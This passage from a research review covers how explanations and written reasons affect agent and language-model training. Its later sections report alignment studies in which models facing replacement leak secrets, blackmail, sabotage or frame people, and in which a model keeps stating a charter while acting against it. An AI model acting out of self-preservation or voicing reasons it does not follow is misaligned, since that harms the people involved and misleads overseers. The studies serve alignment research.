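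However, shuffled explanations still helped GPT-3. When there was a misleading cue, they raised its accuracy by 2.85 points on average in tests by Ludan and colleagues, compared with 10.25 for correct explanations. Ludan and colleagues suggest that even irrelevant explanations may distract the model from the cue, acting as a form of regularisation. But they swapped explanations only between examples with the same label, so a shuffled explanation could still carry information about the answer. A fully random shuffle would show whether the benefit came from that information.

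Training on reasons that are true and well written can still lower a model's accuracy. For a question about where to get a dog, for example, Ross and colleagues had reasons why "pet store" is right and reasons why "park" and "rug" are wrong. Training on reasons for the right answer raised the larger BART's accuracy from 48.3% to 50.5%, though the standard error was 1.3 points. Reasons against the wrong answers lowered it to 44.2%, and a mixture of both lowered it to 46.0%. Cutting all the texts to the same maximum length did not eliminate the drop. Ross and colleagues suggest that reasons against the wrong answers are less closely related to the correct one.

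Lampinen's agents also received explanations of wrong choices, but only after making them. These explanations were about what the agent had just done, whereas the classifiers had to explain what was wrong with options they had never chosen. This difference may be important, since behavioural relevance mattered so much in the wand task, but no experiment here tests it in isolation.

### When the additional loss gets in the way

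Training for reward and training for explanations can pull the same weights in opposite directions. If g_RL is the gradient of the reward loss and g_aux that of the explanation loss, a small update of size η changes the reward loss by approximately

ΔL_RL ≈ −η · ( ‖g_RL‖² + λ · g_RL·g_aux )

The product g_RL·g_aux is positive if the two losses' gradients point in similar directions and negative if they conflict. Suppose ‖g_RL‖² is 1 and the product is −1.5. With Lampinen's usual λ of 0.033, the update still achieves 95% of the improvement from training on reward alone. With λ above 0.67, it increases the reward loss. A small λ therefore limits both the damage from a conflict and how much the agent can learn from explanations.

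Lampinen's agents showed no sign of such a conflict, since predicting explanations did not slow them down even where it was unnecessary.

A network's capacity can also limit how much explanations help. Echchahed and Castro note that a representation with too much information can slow learning and keep the agent from reaching the best policy. Ludan and colleagues give a similar reason why training a model to write explanations lowers its accuracy when the data contain no misleading cue. Part of every update, they say, goes into learning to write the explanations. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.75 points for the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and by 13.2 points for the smallest, with 2.7 billion.

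Lampinen's networks were far smaller still, yet they benefited, but their target explanations were much easier to learn because the wording never varied. People can phrase the same reason in dozens of ways, and a small network may use much of its capacity on wording that is irrelevant to the task. If so, short, uniform explanations should work better for small agents than natural prose, but none of these studies compared the two.

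### Rules with exceptions and explanations with mistakes

Explaining can impair people's learning of rules with exceptions, seemingly because it leads them to search for broad patterns. Williams and colleagues concluded this from two experiments, one with artefacts and one with social categories.

Explanation prediction wouldn't necessarily have this effect on agents, because the target sentence can include the exception when an episode breaks the usual rule. But it could when people write the targets, because an annotator who believes in a simple rule may describe exceptions as if they followed it.

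Random mistakes are less serious than consistent ones. Suppose an annotator names the wrong texture 10% of the time, with each of the five wrong textures equally likely. A head with no information about texture has a loss of 1.79 on that word. A head that identifies texture perfectly can reach 0.49, with the remaining loss due to the annotator's mistakes. Encoding texture therefore still lowers the loss by 1.30, which is 73% of the reduction possible with perfect annotation. But a consistent mistake about which dimension matters could steer the agent to the wrong feature, as in the confounded room.

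Hase and Bansal tested noisy and incomplete explanations in their counting task. When they added a random error of up to 2 to each number to be counted, accuracy with ideal retrieval fell from about 98% to 92%. The model could read several explanations for the same index, so the errors partly cancelled out. They also split each explanation into two halves. With ideal retrieval, the model could combine the halves and still reach about 98%, but when it had to learn which explanations to retrieve, accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower. In both cases the model read the explanations before answering, whereas an agent that predicts them would have to average out the errors over many training steps.

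### Who writes the explanations?

Lampinen's simulator generated explanations for free, but a robot in a real kitchen has no simulator to describe what it sees. Lampinen and colleagues consider explanation an especially natural way for people to give feedback, but their agents needed a great many sentences. At the prices Kumar and colleagues paid, describing 100,000 situations just once each would cost more than $30,000.

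A pretrained model can write most of the explanations for some tasks. Ludan and colleagues showed GPT-3 ten training examples with human-written explanations and had it explain a new example. They added the result to the collection and repeated the process until the whole training set had explanations. Fine-tuning on these texts raised accuracy under misleading cues by 8.3 points on CREAK, compared with 10.0 for human explanations, and by 10.1 points on e-SNLI, compared with 13.1. GPT-3 received the correct label each time, so it did not have to solve the examples itself.

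An image-captioning model could supply an agent with property explanations. Lampinen and colleagues mention their own later work, in which abstractions from such models improved exploration. They warned in 2022 that these models might not capture the causal structure of a task and might fail on images unlike their training data, such as Atari games. Pretrained models have improved greatly since then, but in the confounded room a person would still have to specify which dimension matters, though perhaps only once. The model could then write the individual sentences.

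Whether explanations are worth collecting also depends on how much they help compared with more labelled examples. In Hase and Bansal's counting task, 5,000 examples with explanations helped more than 50,000 without. But on their relation dataset, a researcher with a fixed budget would have done better buying more labelled examples.

People cannot provide explanations for what they do not understand. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of protein structure prediction, where deep learning is valuable partly because people do not understand the domain well. Some domains may be so complex that no simple explanation is correct, and forcing a system to follow one could make it worse. Explanation prediction may do less harm there than stricter methods, since the policy can still use other features. In other domains, a simple explanation may exist that people have not yet found. Lampinen and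 colleagues propose training agents to explain many tasks that people do understand, in the hope that the agents will learn to produce useful explanations for tasks that people cannot explain.

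## Does the effect carry over to agents built on language models?

Explanations can help agents built on language models, even when the agents only read them, which did nothing for Lampinen's agents. Training on explanations can help too. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, improved a programming agent by training it only on its own written accounts of past attempts. Written reasons can also determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but this influence is fragile. In one experiment, a model largely stopped acting on its reasons once 2% of the examples contradicted them, although it continued to state them.

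### What changes when the agent already knows the language

Lampinen's agents had to learn what words such as "striped" referred to by predicting them over many episodes. A language model is trained on vast amounts of text before its first task, so it can usually apply a sentence such as "the target was the only striped object" the first time the sentence appears in its prompt.

A language model starts with the usual meanings of words. This removes the likely reason why reading explanations didn't help Lampinen's agents, which had to learn from reward alone how to use the text. False explanations should also have a different effect. Swapping the words "triangle" and "square" would probably have made no difference to Lampinen's agents, but it would mislead a language model.

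Explanations may also play a different role in language models. In the odd-one-out rooms, predicting explanations helped the network learn features, such as texture, that it otherwise failed to learn. A language model already has many of the features it needs. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same language model on the same data, one with reward and one by imitating written solutions, and compared their internal features. Most features were common to the original model and the trained ones. Reward training largely preserved the original representation, whereas imitation quickly added many specialised features. The study did not test explanations, but it suggests that a language model often has to learn which of its existing features to use, more than how to compute new ones.

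### The wand task in words

In their 2023 study, Lampinen and colleagues included an early test of a language model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and had been trained only to predict the next word. They turned the wand task into text. The prompt described the objects, and the model chose which object to change and which of its features to alter. In the final trial, it chose among objects that were each unique in a different dimension. The researchers counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its choice.

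Each prompt began with four complete example episodes, in which the dimension that determined the reward was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The test episode used the third, in this case texture. The model generalised to the new dimension only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Either helped somewhat by itself, but the results were most reliable with both. On new episodes with the two familiar dimensions, the model had some success even without explanations or reasoning.

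The model's weights never changed in this test, so the result shows a benefit from reading explanations, not from training to predict them. The model also wrote its own explanations and reasoning during the test episode, and some of the benefit may come from that additional computation before the final choice. The test used only three prompts per condition, and the researchers had selected the examples for good performance on the familiar dimensions.

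Later systems built the same idea into agents. In Reflexion (2023), an agent comments on its failed attempt, stores the comment and reads it before trying again. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, cites Reflexion's 91% success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The survey also describes how this approach can fail: a model often has the same blind spots when criticising its work as when producing it, and reflection cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Test results and error messages can provide the missing information, although the model may still misjudge what caused the error.

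### One attempt or all later ones

Tayal and colleagues use the term "verbal reinforcement learning" for all methods in which an agent improves through feedback in words, and classify them by when the words take effect. Some text defines the task before the agent starts, for example by stating the goal or by giving a language model what it needs to write a reward function. Other text guides a single attempt. A comment such as "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4" may correct the current answer, but the model will repeat the mistake in later attempts unless someone stores the comment and shows it again. Text used in training changes the model's weights and so affects every later attempt.

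The same sentence can serve more than one of these purposes. When a programming agent's patch fails a test, the error message helps it revise the patch. If researchers later train the model on the record of that session, the message also contributes to a lasting change in it.

Training methods differ in how much of the text they keep. They range from training the model on whole critiques to reducing a judgement such as "A is better than B because it covers the special case" to a preference for A, which discards the reason. Das and colleagues' reward bonuses had the same drawback.

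### Training on the agent's own retrospections

Light and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which explanations are the only training target. Their method, Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts to fix a fault in a real software project.
2. It receives a record of its actions, what it observed, its final patch and any test results.
3. It writes several retrospections, which identify an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, a correction if one is needed, and when the lesson applies.
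4. Training raises the probability of the words in the retrospections, and the agent starts on new attempts with the updated weights.

The loss has the same form as in explanation prediction:

L = − (1/T) Σ_j log p(y_j | h, y_1, …, y_{j−1})

Here y_j is the j-th token of a retrospection, h is the record of the attempt together with the instruction to reflect on it, and the sum runs over all T retrospection tokens in the batch. The agent's recorded actions are part of h, so the loss does not directly change their probability. ROFT keeps only the auxiliary loss from the earlier formula, L_RL + λ·L_aux. The agent does not see old retrospections during later attempts, so any benefit must come from the changed weights.

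In one example, the agent repaired a testing tool that left old data behind whenever a test failed. According to the retrospection, the right decision was to clear the data when the error occurred, because the usual clean-up step did not run in that case. A reward of 1 for the finished patch would have applied equally to this decision and to each time the agent opened an irrelevant file.

The reward-only baseline was GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each reward r_i with the group's average r̄. In its simplest form, the strength of the update is

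A_i = r_i − r̄

If one of four attempts succeeds, the model's actions in that attempt become more probable in proportion to 0.75, and those in each failed attempt become less probable in proportion to 0.25. If all four fail, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Light and colleagues therefore trained on 767 problems that the original model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, a choice that favours GRPO. They started both methods from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and tested them on two sets of unseen programming tasks:

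| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.2% | 23.9% |
| GRPO, 40 updates | 48.0% | 25.3% |
| ROFT, 20 updates | 49.2% | 26.8% or 29.0% |

The paper gives two different figures for the last score. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a single pass has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and ROFT's 1.2-point lead over GRPO could be due to chance. A 9-billion-parameter model gave a similar result, with 58.8% for ROFT and 55.8% for GRPO. The difference in speed is clearer, since ROFT reached 49.0% on the first test after 1.29 hours of training, while GRPO took 8.30 hours to reach 48.0%.

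### Can explanations start learning when every attempt fails?

In the hardest of Nasir's gridworld tasks, explanation prediction could not help because the agent never earned a reward. ROFT needs no reward, so it might still work in such cases. Light and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on single tasks that the original had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another.

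These rates are so low that the original model might already have succeeded this often. A model with a 1.75% success rate has about a one-in-three chance of failing 64 times in a row, and a model with a 3.29% success rate has about a 12% chance. The result on a third task is more convincing. Training on retrospections raised the success rate there from about 3% (2 of the original model's 64 attempts) to 12%.

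### Does the content of a retrospection matter?

To test whether ROFT helps with credit assignment, Light and colleagues had another language model, GPT-6 Astra, label each step in a set of recorded attempts as correct or incorrect. They then checked which steps had become more probable after ten updates. ROFT had made 32% of correct steps and 21% of incorrect ones more probable. For GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%, so training on the reward had barely distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones by then. The labels are one model's judgements, but they are the same for both methods.

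Changing what the agent wrote about also changed its behaviour. In one version, the agent had to explain after each success how it could have solved the task more directly. It then used 13.1% fewer steps in later attempts than an agent trained on ordinary retrospections, although the loss did not penalise length.

Another test kept the retrospections fixed and gave some of their words more weight. After one update, the model succeeded in 50.6% of its attempts at 64 training problems when all words counted equally, 54.4% when corrections counted double, and 54.2% when evidence counted double. If any fluent text had the same effect, the choice of words to emphasise should make little difference. Training on retrospections shuffled among attempts, as researchers have done with classifiers, would test this more directly.

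The retrospections were just as useful when the agent did not know whether its patch had passed the final tests. The score on SWE-bench Verified was 49.2% in both cases. Light and colleagues suggest that the record already contained enough evidence, such as the results of tests the agent had run itself. However, nobody corrected the retrospections, whereas Lampinen's simulator supplied true sentences. Light and colleagues warn that training a model this way may reinforce plausible but mistaken explanations.

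ROFT also uses the same network to write the retrospection and choose the actions, rather than adding a separate explanation head. The gradient from each word of the retrospection reaches the network's representations of its actions and observations. This may be why predicting explanations carries over to behaviour here, whereas co-training on separate examples did little for robot policies. After one update, the model's predictions changed 3.45 times as much in its reasoning as in its tool calls.

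### Turning a corrected answer into a first answer

Researchers can also use feedback to obtain a better answer and then train on the answer instead of the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) calls one such method Self Distillation. The model first answers a question x_0. It then receives a written critique and produces a revised answer y_1 from a longer prompt, x_1, which includes the critique. Training makes the model more likely to give y_1 in response to x_0 alone. The quantity to maximise is the average of

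π(y_1 | x_0) / π_ref(y_1 | x_1) · A(x_0, y_1)

The numerator is the probability that the model gives the revised answer without feedback. The denominator is a reference probability that corrects for the easier prompt under which the model found the answer, much as the ratio in V-trace corrects for an outdated policy. A estimates how good the answer is from its reward. The written feedback therefore changes which answers the model tries, while the reward still determines which it should learn.

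Suppose a model answers 5% of questions correctly at first and 40% after a critique. In 100 attempts, reward-only training has five correct answers to reinforce, while Self Distillation has 40. But the best corrections can be the hardest to learn. Suppose a revised answer has a probability of 0.2 with the critique and 0.002 without it. If 0.2 is the reference probability in the denominator, the ratio is 0.01 and the update is very small, so the choice of reference probability matters a great deal.

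Here the model receives the explanation as an input during training but not afterwards. A companion method, RLTF-FM, is closer to explanation prediction because, according to Light and colleagues, the model also learns to predict the feedback while it trains on reward.

Some environments offer no reliable reward. A website, for example, may accept a form without showing whether every entry was right. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from recordings of an expert and have the agent try other actions in the same situations. If it enters an invalid date while booking a flight, for instance, it sees the error message. In one version of the method, the agent compares such outcomes with the expert's and explains in writing why the expert's action was better. The researchers then train it to produce the explanation together with the expert's action.

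A second version trains the agent to predict what each action leads to, without an explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that both versions did better than imitation alone in eight environments, from household navigation to web browsing. Both also gave later reward training a better starting point than imitation did. An agent can thus learn from a bad action either through an explanation or by predicting the action's consequences.

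### Instructions to use or ignore a feature

In the deconfounded test, each of Lampinen's agents had one fixed preference for colour, shape or texture. A user can instead tell a language model which feature to use. In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) trained models to change their answer according to which feature the user names.

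Take a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In one well-known dataset, the name "Spielberg" appears mostly in positive reviews, so a model may treat the name itself as praise. For a negative review that mentions Spielberg, the training targets would be:

| Instruction | Correct output in training |
|---|---|
| None | Negative |
| Focus on the sentiment | Negative |
| Ignore the director's name | Negative |
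| Focus on the director's name | Positive |

The loss is the usual one for a language model, −log p(y_focus | I, I_focus, x), where x is the review, I the general task instruction, I_focus the instruction about features and y_focus the output from the table. The last row forces the model to treat the director's name and the sentiment as separate features that it can use or ignore, even though nobody wants a classifier that judges a film by its director.

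The method depends on training data in which the misleading feature doesn't always predict the label. If every review that mentioned Spielberg were positive, all four rows would have the same output, and the model could ignore the instruction without increasing its loss. Lamb and colleagues therefore made the misleading feature independent of the true label in their controlled experiments. For the features in training, this makes the task easier than Lampinen's confounded room, where only the explanations separated colour from shape. However, Lamb and colleagues report that the models also followed instructions about features that had not appeared in training. A model that has learned to follow such instructions in general may not need examples that separate each new feature from the label.

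Such an instruction must be included every time the model should follow it. This gives users more control, since they can change the relevant feature from one question to the next, but if someone forgets the instruction, the model falls back on its default behavior.

### A sentence that keeps a trait from being learned

Text can also influence which of two traits that appear together in the training data a model keeps after the text is removed. *Inoculation prompting* does this by asking for the unwanted trait during training. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a model was trained on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but used less Spanish once the prompt was removed.

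Mentioning shape made agents use shape in the deconfounded test because Lampinen's agents had to predict the sentence, so the loss pushed them to encode shape. An inoculation prompt works differently because the model reads it as input, which makes the Spanish that follows easier to predict. Suppose the model would give a Spanish opening word a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.9 with it. The prompt cuts the loss on that word from 4.6 to 0.1 before any training, leaving little to push the model towards Spanish in general. The same thing probably went wrong when Lampinen's agents both read and predicted explanations.

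*Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts worked only when they fit the trait, so the meaning of the prompt matters. An agent that starts with no language could not use that meaning. But a prompt aimed at one trait can also affect another. Inoculating against Spanish also changed how strongly models learned to write in capitals, for reasons that remain unclear. The experiments covered only imitation of written examples, not reinforcement learning.

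### Training on the reasons for good behaviour

Companies that build language models face a larger version of the confounding problem. They can show a model many examples of good behaviour, but several motives could explain the same behaviour. A model may refuse to help with a fraud out of concern for the victim, because the word "fraud" triggers a refusal, or because it has learned what its evaluators reward. Developers have begun to train models on the reasons for good behaviour as well as on examples of it.

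Li and colleagues, who ran the cheese experiment, also applied their method to a more serious problem. In their test, a model in charge of a company's email discovers that it may soon be replaced and could prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The researchers first trained models on documents about how an AI should behave and why, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and then on simple conversations that showed the desired behaviour.

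Training on both the documents and the conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left it at 48% and 14%. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, the second model did almost as well without the documents, so the documents may mainly reduce the amount of training data needed.

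Anthropic reports similar experiments on its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier Claude model in situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model refusing to misbehave in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated the examples again with additional instructions that led the model to discuss its values and ethics, and removed those instructions before training. Training on the new examples lowered the rate to about 3%, although the behaviour in both sets was equally good.

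The model was also trained on conversations in which it faced no temptation itself but advised people who did. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, it did as well on the test as with about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and it did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The improvement cannot have come from a habit of declining one particular kind of offer, because the model received no such offers in these conversations.

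### Reasons or just more text?

More text about ethics might help regardless of the reasons it gives, so these experiments need controls. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in every set and found similar results. This rules out the number of examples as the cause, but the sets could still differ in the length or general quality of their answers. With their advice data, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19% instead of about 1% when they left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles better. That step may have improved the reasons, other qualities of the answers, or both.

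Li and colleagues compared three sets of guidelines with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added reasons, and the third added many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. The amount of training text was the same for all three. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, so some of the benefit came from having more guidance of any kind. Reasons were better than subrules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In one model, this occurred in 20% of cases with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In a second model, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

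OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result with another kind of control. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices and another on the same number about AIs that make bad choices. The documents also gave the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. A third model received neither set. All three then learned to solve maths, programming and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

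On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected. But in more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad choices mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. If the reasons had shaped the models' motives, opposite reasons should have led to opposite behaviour. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made the topic of AI safety more prominent. However, these documents were stories and articles about fictional AIs, and the models were not then trained on examples of the desired behaviour. Li and colleagues found that their documents worked well only together with such examples.

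In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, around five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new structure is meant to explain why a model should act as it does. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* adds that current models do not yet fully reflect the document and that the company is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles. The update came with no experiment on whether explaining the values works better than listing them.

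Rewards can also make good behaviour carry over to new fields without explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial traits in one field, such as health, improved a model's behaviour elsewhere. A fair test of explanations would therefore compare them with well-chosen rewards as well as examples alone.

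### Reciting a reason without acting on it

A model can learn to state a reason and still choose on some other basis. The clearest case is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which uses an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, and another copy on documents about maximising profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

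When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. This matches the deconfounded test in Lampinen's room experiment, except that the explanations came before the ambiguous examples instead of alongside them.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that contradicted the documents. The model trained on the charter then followed it 13% of the time. The model trained on profit fell from 92% to 46%. How Lampinen's agents would respond to explanations that contradict a small share of the training signal remains an open question, and this result is the nearest available answer.

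The change in the models was justified in one respect. After the replacement, the motive in each model's documents failed on 164 of its 8,192 examples, and only the opposing motive fitted them all. Hase and Bansal's formula for explanations as priors gives an idea of how quickly such evidence adds up. Suppose the documents make the charter motive a million times as plausible as the profit motive, and each contradicting example is five times as probable under the profit motive. Nine examples then outweigh the documents, since 5⁹ is almost two million. A real network does not calculate this way, but the figures illustrate why 164 examples of what to output can outweigh 190 million tokens about what the motive should be.

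More worrying, although the model's behaviour changed, in conversation it described the charter and said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before. When all the examples were ambiguous, it kept to the charter even when the right crew cost much more. After the 2% replacement, it abandoned the charter more often as the extra cost rose.

The effect also depended on the training method. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned from the ambiguous examples by imitating written answers, but by only 8 points when it learned the same task from reward without writing out its reasoning. A version that did write out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheaper crew.

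Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link between what models can recall and how they behave. They trained models on different amounts of text about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of its models' values. Models that recalled the document better also gave better answers to open questions and were less likely to resort to blackmail. In the best case, training on text about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded the same harmless behaviour that the texts gave reasons for. In the trading experiments, by contrast, the reward was consistent with both motives, and the 164 examples contradicted the documents.

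Even there, the model did not fully match the document. Its answers differed depending on whether it was asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and a later production model, Claude Opus 4.5, showed the same difference. Asking a model for its reasons is therefore a poor way to check whether training on them has worked. In the trading world, the two charter-trained models gave similar answers in conversation and differed only when they had to choose between a crew the charter favoured and a cheaper one.
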